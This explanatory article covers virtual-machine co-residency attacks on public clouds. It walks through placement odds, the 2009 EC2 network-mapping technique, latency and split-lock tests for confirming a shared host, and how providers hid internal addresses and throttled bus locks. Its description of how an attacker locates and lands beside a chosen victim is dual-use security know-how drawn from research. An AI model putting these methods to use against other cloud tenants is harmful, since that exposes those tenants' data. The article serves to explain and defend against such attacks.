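# Virtual machine co-residency attacks on public clouds and how providers hardened placement

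## What a co-residency attack is and why placement comes first

In a co-residency attack, one customer of a public cloud attacks another whose software runs on the same physical server. Public clouds such as Amazon EC2, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out computing power on demand and routinely put several customers on one machine. The attacker rents capacity like any other customer, gets some of it onto the victim's machine, and then uses the shared hardware to spy on the victim or disrupt its software. Research on these attacks began with *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues, 2009), which showed on EC2 that an outsider could deliberately get onto the same machine as a victim.

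### Why strangers share a server

A cloud customer rents a virtual machine (VM), or instance, which is a computer defined in software, with its own operating system and what looks like its own processor, memory and disk. The physical server underneath is called the host, and a program on it, the hypervisor, runs the VMs and keeps them apart. According to the *Traditional virtualization primer* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, a VM runs most of its instructions directly on the host's processor, without involving the hypervisor. The hypervisor steps in only when the VM tries something privileged, such as writing to a processor control register. It then emulates a permitted result and hands control back. This is fast, but it also means that programs belonging to different tenants (customers sharing hardware) run on the same physical processor.

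Providers share hosts because servers are large and most customers' needs are small. In *Coach*, Reidys, Zardoshti and colleagues (2025) traced more than a million VMs on Azure over two weeks in May 2024. The median VM had four cores and less than 16 GB of memory, and most VMs that ran for over a day used, on average, less than half of their allotted processor capacity. A private server for each of these customers would be mostly idle. Varadarajan, Zhang and colleagues (2015) note in *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds* that sharing raises utilisation and so allows lower prices.

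Providers are also under pressure to pack VMs more tightly. Reidys and colleagues designed a system that puts VMs with busy periods at different hours on the same host, and found that it could fit up to about 26% more VMs. *LAVA* (2024) describes a production system at Google that predicts how long each VM will run and uses the prediction to choose a host. It cut stranded processor capacity by about 3% and stranded memory by about 2%. Capacity is stranded when nobody can rent it because the host has run out of another resource. A provider that pursues savings this small will not give every customer a private machine by default, though it may sell one at a higher price.

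### What the hypervisor separates, and what it leaves shared

On today's EC2, an ordinary VM gets its own processor cores and memory pages for as long as it stays on the host, according to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*. Each core has its own level 1 and level 2 caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data, so on nearly all instance types VMs on the same host do not share those either. The cheaper "burstable" instances are less separated, because AWS promises the same cores and memory to more VMs than could all use them at once. Two such VMs may take turns on a core, and the hypervisor clears out what the first one left behind before the second one runs.

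VMs that do not share a core can still share other hardware. Some instance sizes share the last-level cache, a larger store that serves many cores, with their neighbours. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance types* also lists the network and the disk subsystem as shared. Each shared part is a possible side channel, a route by which information leaks through hardware or timing rather than through an interface built to convey it. VMs on EC2 shared more hardware in 2009, when they still routinely took turns on the same cores. That year, Ristenpart and colleagues listed caches, branch predictors, the memory bus, disk access and the network as potentially useful to an attacker.

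### What the customer chooses

A customer who launches an instance can partly control where it runs. The customer chooses a region, which AWS's *Regions and Zones* defines as a separate geographic area, and can either name one of its several availability zones or let AWS pick. The zones are isolated from one another so that a failure in one need not bring down the rest. The customer also chooses an instance type, a particular combination of processor, memory and storage, which determines the kind of hardware the host must have. When Ristenpart and colleagues ran their experiments, the American region of EC2 had three zones and five Linux instance types, making fifteen combinations, and the small type cost ten cents an hour.

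A placement algorithm, not the customer, chooses the host, and providers generally do not publish their algorithms. The result may depend on how loaded each machine is, how many machines there are, and how many other launch requests arrive at the same time. Customers can still choose several of the algorithm's inputs, namely the region, the instance type, the number of instances and the time of launch. Varadarajan and colleagues call a set of such choices a launch strategy. Honest customers make these choices for convenience and cost, but an attacker can use them to try to influence where instances are placed.

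### Placement, extraction and the attacker's means

Ristenpart and colleagues split the attack into two steps. The attacker first gets a malicious VM onto the target's host (placement), then extracts confidential information from the target (extraction). They also set the assumptions that most later work has kept.

In this threat model, the provider is honest, and nobody bribes its employees or takes over its management systems. The attacker is an outsider who pays for instances like any other customer. Ordinary hacking, such as breaking into the victim's web server over the internet, is excluded because it is old and well understood, and the focus is on attacks that the cloud newly makes possible. The attacker may hold several accounts, which mattered in practice because EC2 then limited each account to 20 running instances. Ristenpart and colleagues considered it trivial to get more accounts.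 Varadarajan and colleagues allow an unlimited number of accounts but limit the attacker's money, reasoning that no provider can hold out against an adversary with limitless resources. This seems the right way to set up the problem, because it lets us ask how much an attack costs as well as whether it is possible.

The attacker is equally limited in work on serverless platforms, which run customers' functions on demand and choose all the hosts. In *Bit of a Close Talker* (Shao, Nazari and colleagues, 2025), the attacker can only invoke functions and read the results.

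Some attackers are satisfied with landing beside any of a thousand web shops, while others want one particular company's server. Ristenpart and colleagues note that both kinds of attacker rely on the same basic attack, and that targeting a particular victim is slower and more expensive. This difference affects how to read almost any success rate in this field, because a method that reliably reaches some victim may be nearly useless against a chosen one.

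### Why the first step deserves its own study

Once on the victim's host, an attacker may read traces of the victim's activity from shared caches or slow the victim down by competing for the same resources. *Kumo* (2026), a simulator for studying serverless cloud security, includes the second of these among its threats. A flaw in the hypervisor can expose far more. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reported that researchers had read 127 GB of a host's memory from inside a VM at the cloud provider DigitalOcean.

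These attacks work only from the victim's physical host. Yet Shao and colleagues observe that most side-channel research concentrates on the theft and neglects the steps before it. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (2024) lists getting onto the victim's host as step zero and the cache techniques as steps one to three.

In *Rain*, a recent attack on Google's cloud, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues combined two old processor vulnerabilities to steal the private key of a web server in a neighbouring VM, in 15 hours on average. To protect other customers, they ran both the attacker and victim VMs on hosts reserved for their own use. AWS and Google confirmed that these hosts run the same hardware and software as shared ones and differ only in the policy for allocating VMs, so the extraction should carry over to shared hosts. But the experiment bypassed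 the shared-host allocation policy, which determines whether an attacker's VM can end up on the same host as a chosen victim's. VUSec, the Amsterdam research group behind the work, advertises that an attacker can find and leak other customers' keys "in a matter of hours", but that figure excludes the time needed to get onto the victim's host.

*From Colocation to Exfiltration* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) reports that cloud vendors remain sceptical of cache attacks, and that one of their main doubts is whether attackers can get onto the same host as a victim. The paper also demonstrates a leak between tenants on Google Cloud Run, a serverless platform. The vendors' doubt is reasonable, because much of the alarming research on extraction has little bearing on real customers if placement is impractical. If placement is easy, however, customers are protected only by the isolation the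 host provides.

Placement in turn breaks down into three tasks:

1. Narrow down where the target is, for instance to one zone and one instance type.
2. Launch instances in a way that makes them likely to land near it.
3. Confirm whether any of them has landed on the same host.

The third, confirming co-residency, is easy to overlook. The provider does not tell customers who their neighbours are, so an attacker may share a machine with the target without knowing it. Without a way to check, the attacker cannot decide whether to start a 15-hour extraction or give up the machine and try again.

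### How well would pure luck do?

To judge whether an attacker is doing anything clever, one needs to know how often blind chance would succeed. Varadarajan and colleagues supply a yardstick. Suppose a data centre has N hosts, v of which hold one victim instance each, and suppose that the provider assigns every new instance to a host uniformly at random. One attacker instance then hits a victim's host with probability v/N and misses with probability 1 − v/N. If the attacker launches a instances, and each is a separate draw, all of them miss with probability (1 − v/N)^a. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

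1 − (1 − v/N)^a

Take a thousand hosts, a single victim and 20 attacker instances. The chance is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. Changing the numbers gives:

| Hosts (N) | Victim instances (v) | Attacker instances (a) | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 2% |
| 50,000 | 1 | 20 | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 200 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 30 | 60% |

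When the chance of co-residency is small, it is close to a·v/N, where a is the number of attacker instances, v the number of victims and N the number of hosts. Ten times as many victims therefore raise the chance about as much as ten times as many attacker instances, and fifty times as many hosts cut it by a factor of about fifty. As the chance grows, extra instances add less to it, because more of them land beside a victim only when another instance already has.

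The 60% in the last row is the chance of landing beside at least one of the thirty victims. An attacker who wants a particular victim has about a 3% chance with thirty random launches.

Random placement mostly delays an attack and does not make it impossible. If a single victim runs on one of 1,000 hosts, an attacker needs 693 launches for an even chance of sharing its host. Running each instance for one hour at $0.026, the lowest hourly price Varadarajan and colleagues found in their three clouds, would cost about $18, excluding the work of testing each one. With 50,000 hosts, the attacker needs about 34,700 launches and $900. The instances need not all run at once, because each launch is a fresh random draw, but running them in hourly batches of 20 would take 72 days.

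Varadarajan and colleagues chose the formula's simplifications to favour the attacker. It assumes that hosts never fill up, whereas an attacker on a real cloud can't reach a full host. They also set N at 1,000, although the smallest EC2 data centres reportedly held 50,000 servers. (A given instance type runs only on certain hardware, so the relevant pool is smaller than the data centre, but probably not that much smaller.) These choices make the formula hard for an attacker to beat. If some launch strategy on a real cloud still beats it, they say that the cloud has a placement vulnerability, and the result reflects badly on the provider.

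An attacker can improve on the formula's odds by shrinking N. If a thousand hosts were divided evenly among the fifteen combinations of zone and instance type that EC2 offered in 2008, knowing the right combination would leave about 67 candidates. The same 20 instances would then have a 26% chance of finding a single victim, up from 2%. An attacker can also exploit predictable patterns in the placement algorithm, so that launches are no longer random draws. Ristenpart and colleagues did both, and their 20 instances found a specific victim 40% of the time, roughly the chance that random placement would give in a cloud of forty hosts.

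## Mapping a cloud's internal network, and how providers closed the map

In 2008, anyone with an EC2 account could work out the availability zone and instance type of a server behind a website hosted there. Ristenpart and colleagues called this cloud cartography. They started by guessing that Amazon gave each availability zone its own range of internal addresses, which would be convenient because the zones have separate network connections, and perhaps did the same for each instance type. If so, a server's internal address would reveal two of the settings an attacker has to copy to have any chance of getting a virtual machine onto the same physical machine.

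Each EC2 instance had a public address that worked from anywhere on the internet and a private address that worked only inside Amazon's network, where instances used it to reach one another. Ristenpart and colleagues give the example of an instance with the public address 75.101.210.100 and the private address 10.252.146.52. A visitor to a website on that instance would see only the public address.

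### Drawing the map

To find possible targets, the team looked up EC2's public addresses in internet registration records. It found four blocks and kept the three in which it had already seen instances, which held 57,344 addresses. It then tried to connect to each address on the two ports that web servers use. 11,315 addresses answered on port 80, which carries unencrypted web traffic, and 8,375 answered on port 443, which carries encrypted traffic.

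The researchers then used Amazon's domain name system (DNS) to turn these public addresses into private ones. DNS converts names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Every EC2 instance had a public name, and looking up that name returned the public address from outside EC2 but the private address from an instance inside it. The researchers only had to rent an instance and run the lookups from there, which gave them 14,054 distinct private addresses.

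The researchers still had to find out how private addresses related to zone and instance type. They launched 20 instances for each of the fifteen combinations of the two and recorded their private addresses. The three zones used entirely separate ranges. Every instance in Zone 3, for example, had an address beginning with 10.252 or falling in certain parts of 10.253, so the instance at 10.252.146.52 must have been in Zone 3.

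Within each zone, instance types followed a looser but still regular pattern. An attacker and a victim have different accounts, so the team checked that the pattern did not depend on the customer. It waited 39 hours after shutting down its Zone 3 instances, then launched 100 more there from a second account. Of these, 55 received an address that the first account's instances had used, and no address went to two different instance types. The team had assumed that Amazon tied private addresses permanently to physical machines, since anything else would have made traffic much harder to route, and the results fitted that assumption.

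Three hundred samples cover very little of the address space, so the team labelled whole blocks of addresses instead of single ones. An address consists of four numbers, each from 0 to 255, and a "/24" block is the set of 256 addresses that share the first three. By this point the researchers could draw on 4,499 instances launched for various experiments, which had used 977 different private addresses. They also had 611 addresses of a second kind. EC2 ran on the Xen hypervisor, which has a privileged VM on each host, called Dom0, and on EC2 Dom0 carried the network traffic of all the other VMs. Dom0 had an address of its own. From all this the team worked out four rules by hand:

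1. All addresses that share their first two numbers are in the same zone.
2. A /24 block takes the instance type of any sampled instance in it. If the samples differ, the block keeps every type found.
3. A block with one Dom0 address in it contains only Dom0 addresses, and takes the type of the instances that those Dom0s serve.
4. All blocks between one Dom0 block and the next take the type of the first.

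The fourth rule let the researchers label blocks where they had never had an instance. Amazon placed each group of Dom0 addresses just before the addresses of the instances those Dom0s served. If block 8 held the Dom0s of small instances and the next Dom0 block was block 11, then blocks 9 and 10 must hold small instances.

The rules assigned a single zone and a single type to 723 of the 869 blocks in the data (83%). Another 23 got one zone and two possible types, and 123 stayed unlabeled because the team had no samples nearby. Ristenpart and colleagues warned that the map might contain errors, but no instance they encountered contradicted it.

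### How far the map narrowed the search

Once the map existed, locating each new target took almost no effort. An attacker looked up the target's name from inside EC2, found the block containing its private address, read the zone and type off the map, and launched instances with the same settings. Without the map, an attacker who picked a zone and type at random would be right one time in fifteen. After a wrong guess, no number of launches would help, because the instances would go to different machines.

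The gain was uneven, though, because customers were not spread evenly over the fifteen combinations. Ristenpart and colleagues applied the map to more than 6,000 working web servers and found 1,686 of them, about a quarter, in a single group, small instances in Zone 3. An even split would have put 7% there. The group's share of the hosts was probably lower than a quarter, since one host could hold eight small instances. Still, dividing a thousand hosts evenly into pools of 67 overstates how much the map helped an attacker whose target was an ordinary small instance. The map helped more against less common types.

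An attacker could also use the map to rule out targets. Each instance of the two largest types appeared to occupy a whole machine, and the researchers never saw two such instances share a host. If the map labelled a target as one of these types, the target probably had no neighbours.

### Amazon's reply

The trade press began covering the paper at the end of August 2009. In *'Cloud Cartography' and Security*, Miller (2009) reported the security blogger Craig Balding's view that the paper revealed no ready-made exploit for EC2 but opened up a kind of attack that cloud customers had hardly discussed. Amazon responded on 17 September with a security bulletin, *MIT and UC San Diego Researchers Publish Report* (AWS, 2009).

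In the bulletin, AWS acknowledged that cartography "could increase an attacker's probability" of starting an instance on the same server as a chosen target. It added that it was rolling out safeguards to stop attackers from using the techniques in the paper. By October, according to MIT Technology Review, an Amazon spokeswoman was saying that the safeguards were already in place. She declined to say what they were, for security reasons.

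AWS disputed the second half of the paper, on stealing information from a neighbour. It called those attacks hypothetical and said the results came from a carefully controlled laboratory that did not match EC2's configuration. This was only partly right. Ristenpart and colleagues had tested their method for timing a neighbour's keystrokes on their own machine, set up to resemble EC2 but with less noise, but they had measured a neighbour's web traffic through the shared cache on EC2 itself. The bulletin also recommended two-step login and regular changes of access keys, which are sensible ways to protect a customer's account from intruders but do not affect who shares the customer's host.

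Ristenpart and colleagues had already suggested two changes. They thought the fixed link between private addresses and zones and instance types helped attackers map the network more than any other feature. Amazon could break that link, but the network would then be harder to run. It could also give each account its own isolated view of the internal network, so that customers could not translate a stranger's public address into a private one. They expected either change to slow an attacker down but not stop one, because a persistent attacker could still locate a target by timing network traffic or tracing its route.

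### How the map stopped working

In August 2015, Xu, Wang and Wu published *A Measurement Study on Co-residence Threat inside the Cloud*, which compared EC2 with the network that Ristenpart and colleagues had mapped. The study found four changes that each disabled a different part of Ristenpart's method.

Dom0 had disappeared from traceroutes. A traceroute is a test that makes each device along a network path reveal its address in turn, and in 2008 Dom0 had shown up in it like any other device. The third and fourth labelling rules depended entirely on Dom0 addresses. Without them, a mapmaker could label only those blocks in which one of their own instances had landed, and would need many more launches to fill in the rest. (Hiding Dom0 also removed the cheapest test of whether two instances shared a host.)

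Amazon had also obscured the switches and other hops between instances, which made the fallback method, tracing a route to the target to see whose equipment it passed through, less effective.

Private addresses had become more dynamic. In 2008 an address reliably meant the same thing weeks later, so the team could pool data from thousands of launches. Once addresses move around, old samples become misleading, and anyone mapping the network has to keep collecting new ones. Ristenpart and colleagues had expected this change to hinder mapping the most.

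The last change was the virtual private cloud (VPC), a logically separate network that belongs to one customer. It hid a target's private address from everyone else, so the DNS trick no longer worked. Even a leaked address would have been of little use, because it carried no information about Amazon's hardware. According to AWS's 2009 launch announcement, *Introducing Amazon Virtual Private Cloud (VPC)*, customers chose their own range of private addresses, and EC2 gave each instance a random address from that range. Two customers could choose the same range.

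Scanning public addresses was the only step that still worked, and it could not be prevented because a public web server has to accept connections from anyone. An attacker could still list targets but could no longer look up their locations.

It is hard to say how much of this Amazon did because of the 2009 paper, since the company never described its safeguards. VPC also had an obvious commercial purpose. The launch announcement presents it as a way to connect EC2 to a company's existing network and does not mention sharing a host with other customers. In the first version, instances in a VPC had no internet-facing addresses. According to AWS's *A New Approach to Amazon EC2 Networking*, all their outside traffic ran through the customer's own encrypted connection until Amazon opened VPCs to the internet. VPC was therefore of no use at first to the public websites that Ristenpart and colleagues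 had surveyed.

### The slow end of the shared network

VPC protected only the customers who used it, and for several years they had to opt in. Everyone else stayed on the original network, which Amazon later named EC2-Classic. Amazon's chief technology officer describes it in *Farewell EC2-Classic, it's been swell* (All Things Distributed, 2023) as one flat network that all customers shared, using the private addresses that begin with 10.

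Amazon changed the default in 2013. RightScale's *Background of EC2-VPC Announcement* dates the announcement to 11 March and explains that new accounts would get a VPC automatically as the change reached each region. Existing customers kept the old network in regions where they were already running. Route Fifty's *Amazon making virtual private clouds standard for customers* (2013) pointed out that, to get the new default, they had to open a new account or move to a region they had not used before.

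AWS accounts created after 4 December 2013 could use only VPCs, unless a customer had asked support for an exception, according to AWS's *EC2-Classic Networking is Retiring* (2021). The post set 15 August 2022 as the date by which everyone should have left EC2-Classic, but Amazon didn't shut down the last EC2-Classic instance until 15 August 2023.

Almost fourteen years passed between the security bulletin and the end of the network that the paper had mapped. The other three changes had made the 2008 map less reliable well before then. But the strongest of the four protections reached long-standing customers last, and they had the most servers to move.

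### Locating a target by its delays

Even when a provider hides internal addresses, a signal takes longer to reach a distant building than a nearby one. In 2008, Ristenpart and colleagues measured median round trips of about 0.4 to 0.6 milliseconds between instances in the same zone, and 1.0 to 1.2 milliseconds between instances in different zones. An attacker who could measure such delays had a rough idea of an instance's zone without knowing any addresses. Delays could also hint at the instance type if a provider keeps the hosts for one type together on a shared stretch of network.

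Xu and colleagues turned this into a method for targets inside a VPC. For each target, they recorded a set of network delays, which they called a latency vector, and compared it with the vectors of instances whose zone and type they knew. They guessed that the target had the same zone and type as the closest match, and were right about 78% of the time.

A wrong guess sends every launch to the wrong hosts, so the accuracy figure alone does not tell us what the method is worth. In the earlier example of a thousand hosts split evenly into fifteen pools, an attacker who knows the right pool finds a single victim with 20 launches 26% of the time. With a guess that is right 78% of the time, this falls to about 20%, which is still ten times the 2% of an attacker with no idea where to look. (By 2015 EC2 was larger and offered more instance types, so these numbers show only the size of the effect.)

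The uncertainty also makes failure harder to interpret. An attacker who keeps missing may be unlucky in the right pool or may be searching the wrong one. In the same example, the guess is more likely to be wrong than right only after about 85 misses in a row. Only then would it make sense to measure again or try the second-best match. The old map could also be wrong, but it covered thousands of servers at once, whereas each VPC target needs its own measurements.

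Xu and colleagues drew a mixed conclusion, which seems fair. VPC was in wide use by 2015 and suppressed the threat, but they still managed to place instances beside targets inside VPCs, though it took many more launches. This is close to what Ristenpart and colleagues had predicted, that hiding the internal network would make targets harder, but not impossible, to find.

### What a customer can learn about location today

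AWS now publishes its current public address ranges in a downloadable file, mainly so that customers can recognise or block traffic from its services. An attacker therefore no longer has to search registration records to find EC2's addresses, as the 2008 team did. According to AWS, each entry lists a range of addresses, its region, the service that uses it and a "network border group", which is the set of zones from which Amazon announces those addresses to the internet. The entries don't include the instance type or the individual zone, so the file usually narrows a target's location only to a region.

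Zones have also become easier to identify, although only for one's own instances. For many years AWS assigned zone names at random for each account, so one customer's us-east-1a might be another's us-east-1c. AWS explains this as a way to spread customers across zones, rather than as a security measure, because many customers pick the first zone on the list.

Customers with several accounts found the shuffling awkward and looked for ways around it. *Matching EC2 Availability Zones Across AWS Accounts* (2009), published on Alestic, a site about EC2, showed that the ID codes of certain discount offers seemed to be tied to the physical zone. A customer could compare the codes in two accounts to work out which zone names matched.

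Nobody needs that trick now, because each zone has a fixed identifier, such as use1-az1 for one of the six zones in Northern Virginia. AWS documents that this identifier refers to the same physical location in every account. Accounts created since November 2025 also share the same zone names. AWS's *Amazon EC2 now supports Availability Zone ID across several EC2 APIs* (2025) announced on 18 December that customers could launch instances directly by this identifier.

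This slightly helps an attacker with many accounts, who can aim them all at one physical zone without first working out how their zone names correspond. But the identifier of the attacker's own zone does not reveal the victim's. An attacker who learns the victim's zone in another way, such as by measuring delays, can narrow the search in Northern Virginia to one zone in six but would still have to guess the instance type.

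The most detailed information comes from AWS's Instance Topology API, which shows customers how near their instances are to one another. *Introducing the Instance Topology API for ML and HPC workloads* (2023) announced its general availability on 14 November 2023. Customers who train large AI models or run scientific simulations use thousands of instances that constantly exchange data, and the work goes faster when the instances that exchange the most data are close together.

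Amazon EC2 describes an instance's topology by listing the network nodes above it, from the top of Amazon's network down to the node the instance connects to. AWS's *How Amazon EC2 topology works* gives an example with four instances. The first two both have the path 1, 2, 4, so they connect to the same bottom node and are physically close. The third has the path 1, 2, 5 and is further away. The fourth, with the path 1, 3, 6, shares only the top node with the others and is the most distant. For some instance types, the list has four layers instead of three.

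If a list like this had covered other people's instances in 2008, it would have been a better map than the one Ristenpart and colleagues drew. But Amazon limits the interface to the caller's own instances, according to AWS's *DescribeInstanceTopology*, and to certain instance types. In a 2024 version of AWS's documentation, all the supported types were machines for scientific computing, machines with GPUs, or machines with Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. They did not include the ordinary small instance that was the usual target in 2008.

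Amazon also disguises the nodes' names by hashing them separately for each account, according to AWS's *InstanceTopology*. Each name becomes a string that is consistent within one account but different in every other, so two instances from different accounts can run on the same server and still report different strings. If a victim's node names leaked, say in a log file posted online, an attacker could not compare them with their own to see how close their instances were to the victim's. The hashing also stops an attacker from combining the views of several accounts into one map.

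Within a single account, however, the names remain consistent. An attacker could launch batches of instances at different times and check which ones share a bottom node, to learn something about how the placement algorithm groups new instances. The resolution is limited because each identifier stands for a group of physical switches, according to NVIDIA's *AWS Topology Provider*, the documentation for a tool that reads the interface. Two instances that share a bottom node are in the same part of the data centre, but not necessarily on the same host.

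## Testing whether two virtual machines share a host

An attacker who has launched instances in the target's zone still has to find out whether any of them shares a host with the target. Co-residency tests check for signs that two VMs share a host's resources, such as its network path, memory system or clock.

A false negative makes the attacker abandon the target's host, while a false positive makes them waste hours on a stranger's machine. Even a low false positive rate matters, because most launches miss. If a provider places instances at random on a thousand hosts, about one launch in a thousand lands beside a given target. A test that wrongly reports a match for 1% of misses would then raise about ten false alarms for every real hit.

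Several of the most accurate tests require running code on both VMs. Researchers can do this because they usually rent both the "attacker" and the "victim", but a real attacker controls only one. These tests are therefore better for studying how providers place VMs than for confirming that an attack has reached its target.

### Network tests

Ristenpart and colleagues used three signs of co-residency on EC2 in 2008, none of which required access to the victim's machine. The best was the address of Dom0, which carried all network traffic for its host. Customers could find their own Dom0's address by tracing a route out of their instance, because Dom0 was always the first hop. They could find the address of the victim's Dom0 by tracing a route to the victim's web server and looking at the last hop before it. If the two addresses matched, the instances shared a host.

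Private addresses were a cruder sign of co-residence. A host could hold eight small instances, and EC2 appeared to give them consecutive addresses, so two on the same host would have addresses no more than seven apart. The remaining sign was a short round-trip time, since packets between two VMs on the same host did not have to cross the data centre's network. The researchers sent ten probes each time and discarded the first, which was almost always about ten times slower than the rest.

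To check whether these signs were reliable, the team needed a test that did not depend on the network. It built a covert channel, a signal between two cooperating programs, using the host's shared hard disk. To send a 1, the sender read from random places on the disk, which slowed reads by the other virtual machines. To send a 0, it did nothing. The receiver recovered the message by timing its own reads.

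The team launched 20 "victim" and 20 "probe" instances in one zone, three times, and found 31 pairs with the same Dom0 address. It then tried to send a five-bit message in each direction within every pair, and 60 of the 62 attempts succeeded. The other two each had one wrong bit, but in both cases the message in the opposite direction arrived correctly. A receiver guessing at random would get all five bits right only one time in 32, so all 31 pairs almost certainly shared a disk.

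Ristenpart and colleagues concluded that the Dom0 test had an effective false positive rate of zero. They checked only 31 pairs, and a test with a 9% error rate would have about a 5% chance of producing no errors in a sample that small. But each host had its own Dom0, which was also a good reason to believe the result. The experiment did not measure false negatives, because the team sent messages only between instances whose Dom0 addresses already matched.

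Round-trip times supported this result. The median was 0.242 milliseconds between instances on the same host and at least 0.436 milliseconds to instances on other hosts. For later experiments, the team compared private addresses and then confirmed any close match through Dom0. This took at most two packets, so the victim was unlikely to notice.

Amazon later hid Dom0 and the private addresses, but attackers could still measure packet round-trip times. By 2015, these times no longer showed whether two VMs shared a host. Varadarajan and colleagues measured them between pairs of VMs on EC2, Google Compute Engine and Azure, and on all three clouds the times for co-resident pairs overlapped with those for other pairs. Virtual private clouds seem to have caused this, because they force different customers' VMs to communicate through public addresses, and the traffic apparently goes out into the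 data centre's network even when both VMs are on one host.

The disk channel had also become less useful. Many EC2 instance types no longer came with a local disk, and Google and Azure offered only solid-state drives, which have no moving head and therefore produce much smaller delays to detect.

### Slowing down a whole host's memory

Varadarajan and colleagues based their test on the memory system, which the VMs on a host still shared. The test uses atomic operations, in which a processor core reads, changes and writes back a value without interference from other cores. Processors handle memory in blocks called cache lines, typically 64 bytes long. If the value fits inside one line, the core only has to reserve that line, and programs using other data are unaffected.

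If the value straddles two lines, the core has to lock the path to memory for the whole system until it has finished. Engineers call this a split lock. *Memory DoS Attacks in Multi-tenant Clouds* (2016) explains that newer processors avoid locking the memory bus for ordinary atomic operations, but still lock it for those that straddle two lines or use uncached memory. *Bus lock detection and handling* (Yu and Luck, 2021) says that such a lock typically takes thousands of cycles longer than an atomic operation within one line and slows down the other cores too.

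One VM performs split locks continuously while the other measures how fast its own memory responds. The measuring program reads from addresses whose data is never in the cache, in an unpredictable order so that the processor cannot fetch the next one early. Varadarajan and colleagues also wrote a version that counts how many split locks it can complete itself. This version gives a weaker signal but works even when the tester does not know the cache layout. Both versions measure the slowdown relative to a run in which the other VM is idle.

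Earlier contention tests had used the last-level cache. But servers often have two or more processors, each with its own last-level cache, so two VMs on one host may not share a cache. A split lock affects memory access for all the processors. On one of the researchers' own servers, reads took 3.61 times as long when the two programs ran on the same processor and 3.46 times when they ran on different ones. A single run took a tenth of a second.

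Public clouds are noisier than a laboratory because other neighbours also use memory. The researchers therefore alternated between measurements with and without the split locks, so that background activity affected both equally. They took ten samples of each and declared a match only if both the mean and the median exceeded a threshold. They started with a cautious threshold of 1.5 and adjusted it for each cloud's hardware:

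| Cloud | Pairs measured | Slowdown that counted as a match |
|---|---|---|
| Google Compute Engine | 29 | 2 times |
| Amazon EC2 | 300 | 2 times |
| Azure, Intel processors | 278 | 1.5 times |
| Azure, AMD processors | 40 | 1.5 times, on either version of the test |

On Google and EC2, the threshold cleanly separated co-resident pairs from the rest. On Azure's AMD machines, the two groups were much closer together, so a small change in the threshold could change whether a pair was classified as co-resident. The researchers suspected that the cause was the AMD cache's different design or a difference in how AMD processors handle locked instructions.

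The researchers repeated the test by hand on many of the matches and found no false positives. Repeating the same test would expose random noise but not a systematic error, so this check is weaker than the independent disk channel used in 2009. Two VMs with different processor models cannot be on the same host, and the test never matched such a pair, which gives the results some independent support. As Varadarajan and colleagues point out, a match shows only that two VMs share memory hardware, and they may still not share a core or cache that a particular attack needs.

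### Testing a victim from outside

An attacker can run split locks on their own VM but cannot install the measuring program on the victim's. Varadarajan and colleagues timed responses from the victim's website instead. From another VM, they requested pages and files that together were too large for the victim's cache, so the victim had to fetch data from memory. If the website slowed down whenever the attacker's VM performed split locks, that VM shared a host with one of the website's servers.

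A test on EC2 used a copy of a social-networking application, with a load balancer that spread incoming requests over three web servers and a database on a separate VM. One of the web servers shared a host with the attacker. An average request took 4.66 milliseconds normally and 10.6 milliseconds during the split locks, about 2.3 times as long.

Moderate traffic from other visitors unexpectedly made the signal clearer, because when each request takes longer to serve, a queue builds up and adds to the delay. At 750 to 1,000 simultaneous users, the effect stopped growing because the load balancer's network connection had become the bottleneck.

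More web servers weakened the signal, and with nine it was too small to be useful. Averaging explains most of this. If requests are spread evenly, a slowdown that raises the average 2.3 times when it affects one of three servers would raise it only about 1.4 times when it affects one of nine. Large websites are therefore harder to test this way, although they also give the attacker more servers to share a host with. The method works only on a service that answers requests from the public, so testing a private database would need another approach.

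*Co-location Detection on the Cloud* (2016) compared memory-bus locking with two cache-based tests on the same three clouds. One of the cache-based tests profiles how the victim's software uses the last-level cache. It does not require the victim's cooperation, but the two virtual machines must share that cache.

A related approach identifies the kind of software a neighbour is running. *Bolt* (2017) describes a system that measures interference on shared resources for two to five seconds and uses data mining to classify the workload causing it. In a study on EC2, the system correctly identified the characteristics of 385 of 436 workloads (88%). This could help an attacker rule out obviously wrong hosts, but it would seldom identify a specific company because many customers run the same kinds of software.

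### Detecting and throttling split locks

Well-written software rarely performs split locks, so a provider can restrict them without affecting most customers. *BusMonitor*, by Saltaformaggio, Xu and Zhang, proposed restricting them in the hypervisor, and processor makers later added hardware support. Yu and Luck describe two mechanisms on Intel processors. One interrupts a program when it attempts a split lock, and the other alerts the operating system just after a program has locked the bus.

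Linux can ignore these alerts, log a warning, kill the program, or limit the whole system to a set number of bus locks per second, up to 1,000. Yu and Luck calculate that 1,000 locks would occupy about seven million processor cycles a second, which is about 0.35% of the time on a 2 GHz processor. The memory test relies on a slowdown of at least 50%, so even at the highest limit, the signal would disappear among ordinary fluctuations.

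The host has to enforce the limit on bus locks, because an attacker controls the operating system in their own VM and can switch off any protection there. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot CPU bus locks* explains how Linux inside a customer's VM can detect bus locks on recent Intel and AMD processors and slow down the program responsible. This helps an honest customer with badly written software, but it doesn't stop an attacker.

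KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, can interrupt a VM whenever the VM locks the bus and hand control to the provider's software. This feature was off by default in the original code change. In 2021, an *i386* patch to QEMU, a program that manages VMs on top of KVM, used the feature to limit how often a VM can lock the bus. Linux 6.16 later added support for AMD hosts. In 2026, Manali Shukla proposed a change that would log which VM had locked the bus on an AMD host and leave the provider to decide whether to penalize the VM.

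Some hosts already throttle split locks by default. According to *Split lock detection*, a user guide for the Proxmox virtualisation product, hosts with a recent kernel and a suitable processor freeze a VM's virtual core for several milliseconds at each split lock. Such a core could perform at most a few hundred split locks a second. x86.lol's *Split Lock Detection VM Hangs* (2023) found that the penalty could stop an artificial test VM from making any progress. The post recommends turning detection off, which it calls safe "unless you run a public cloud".

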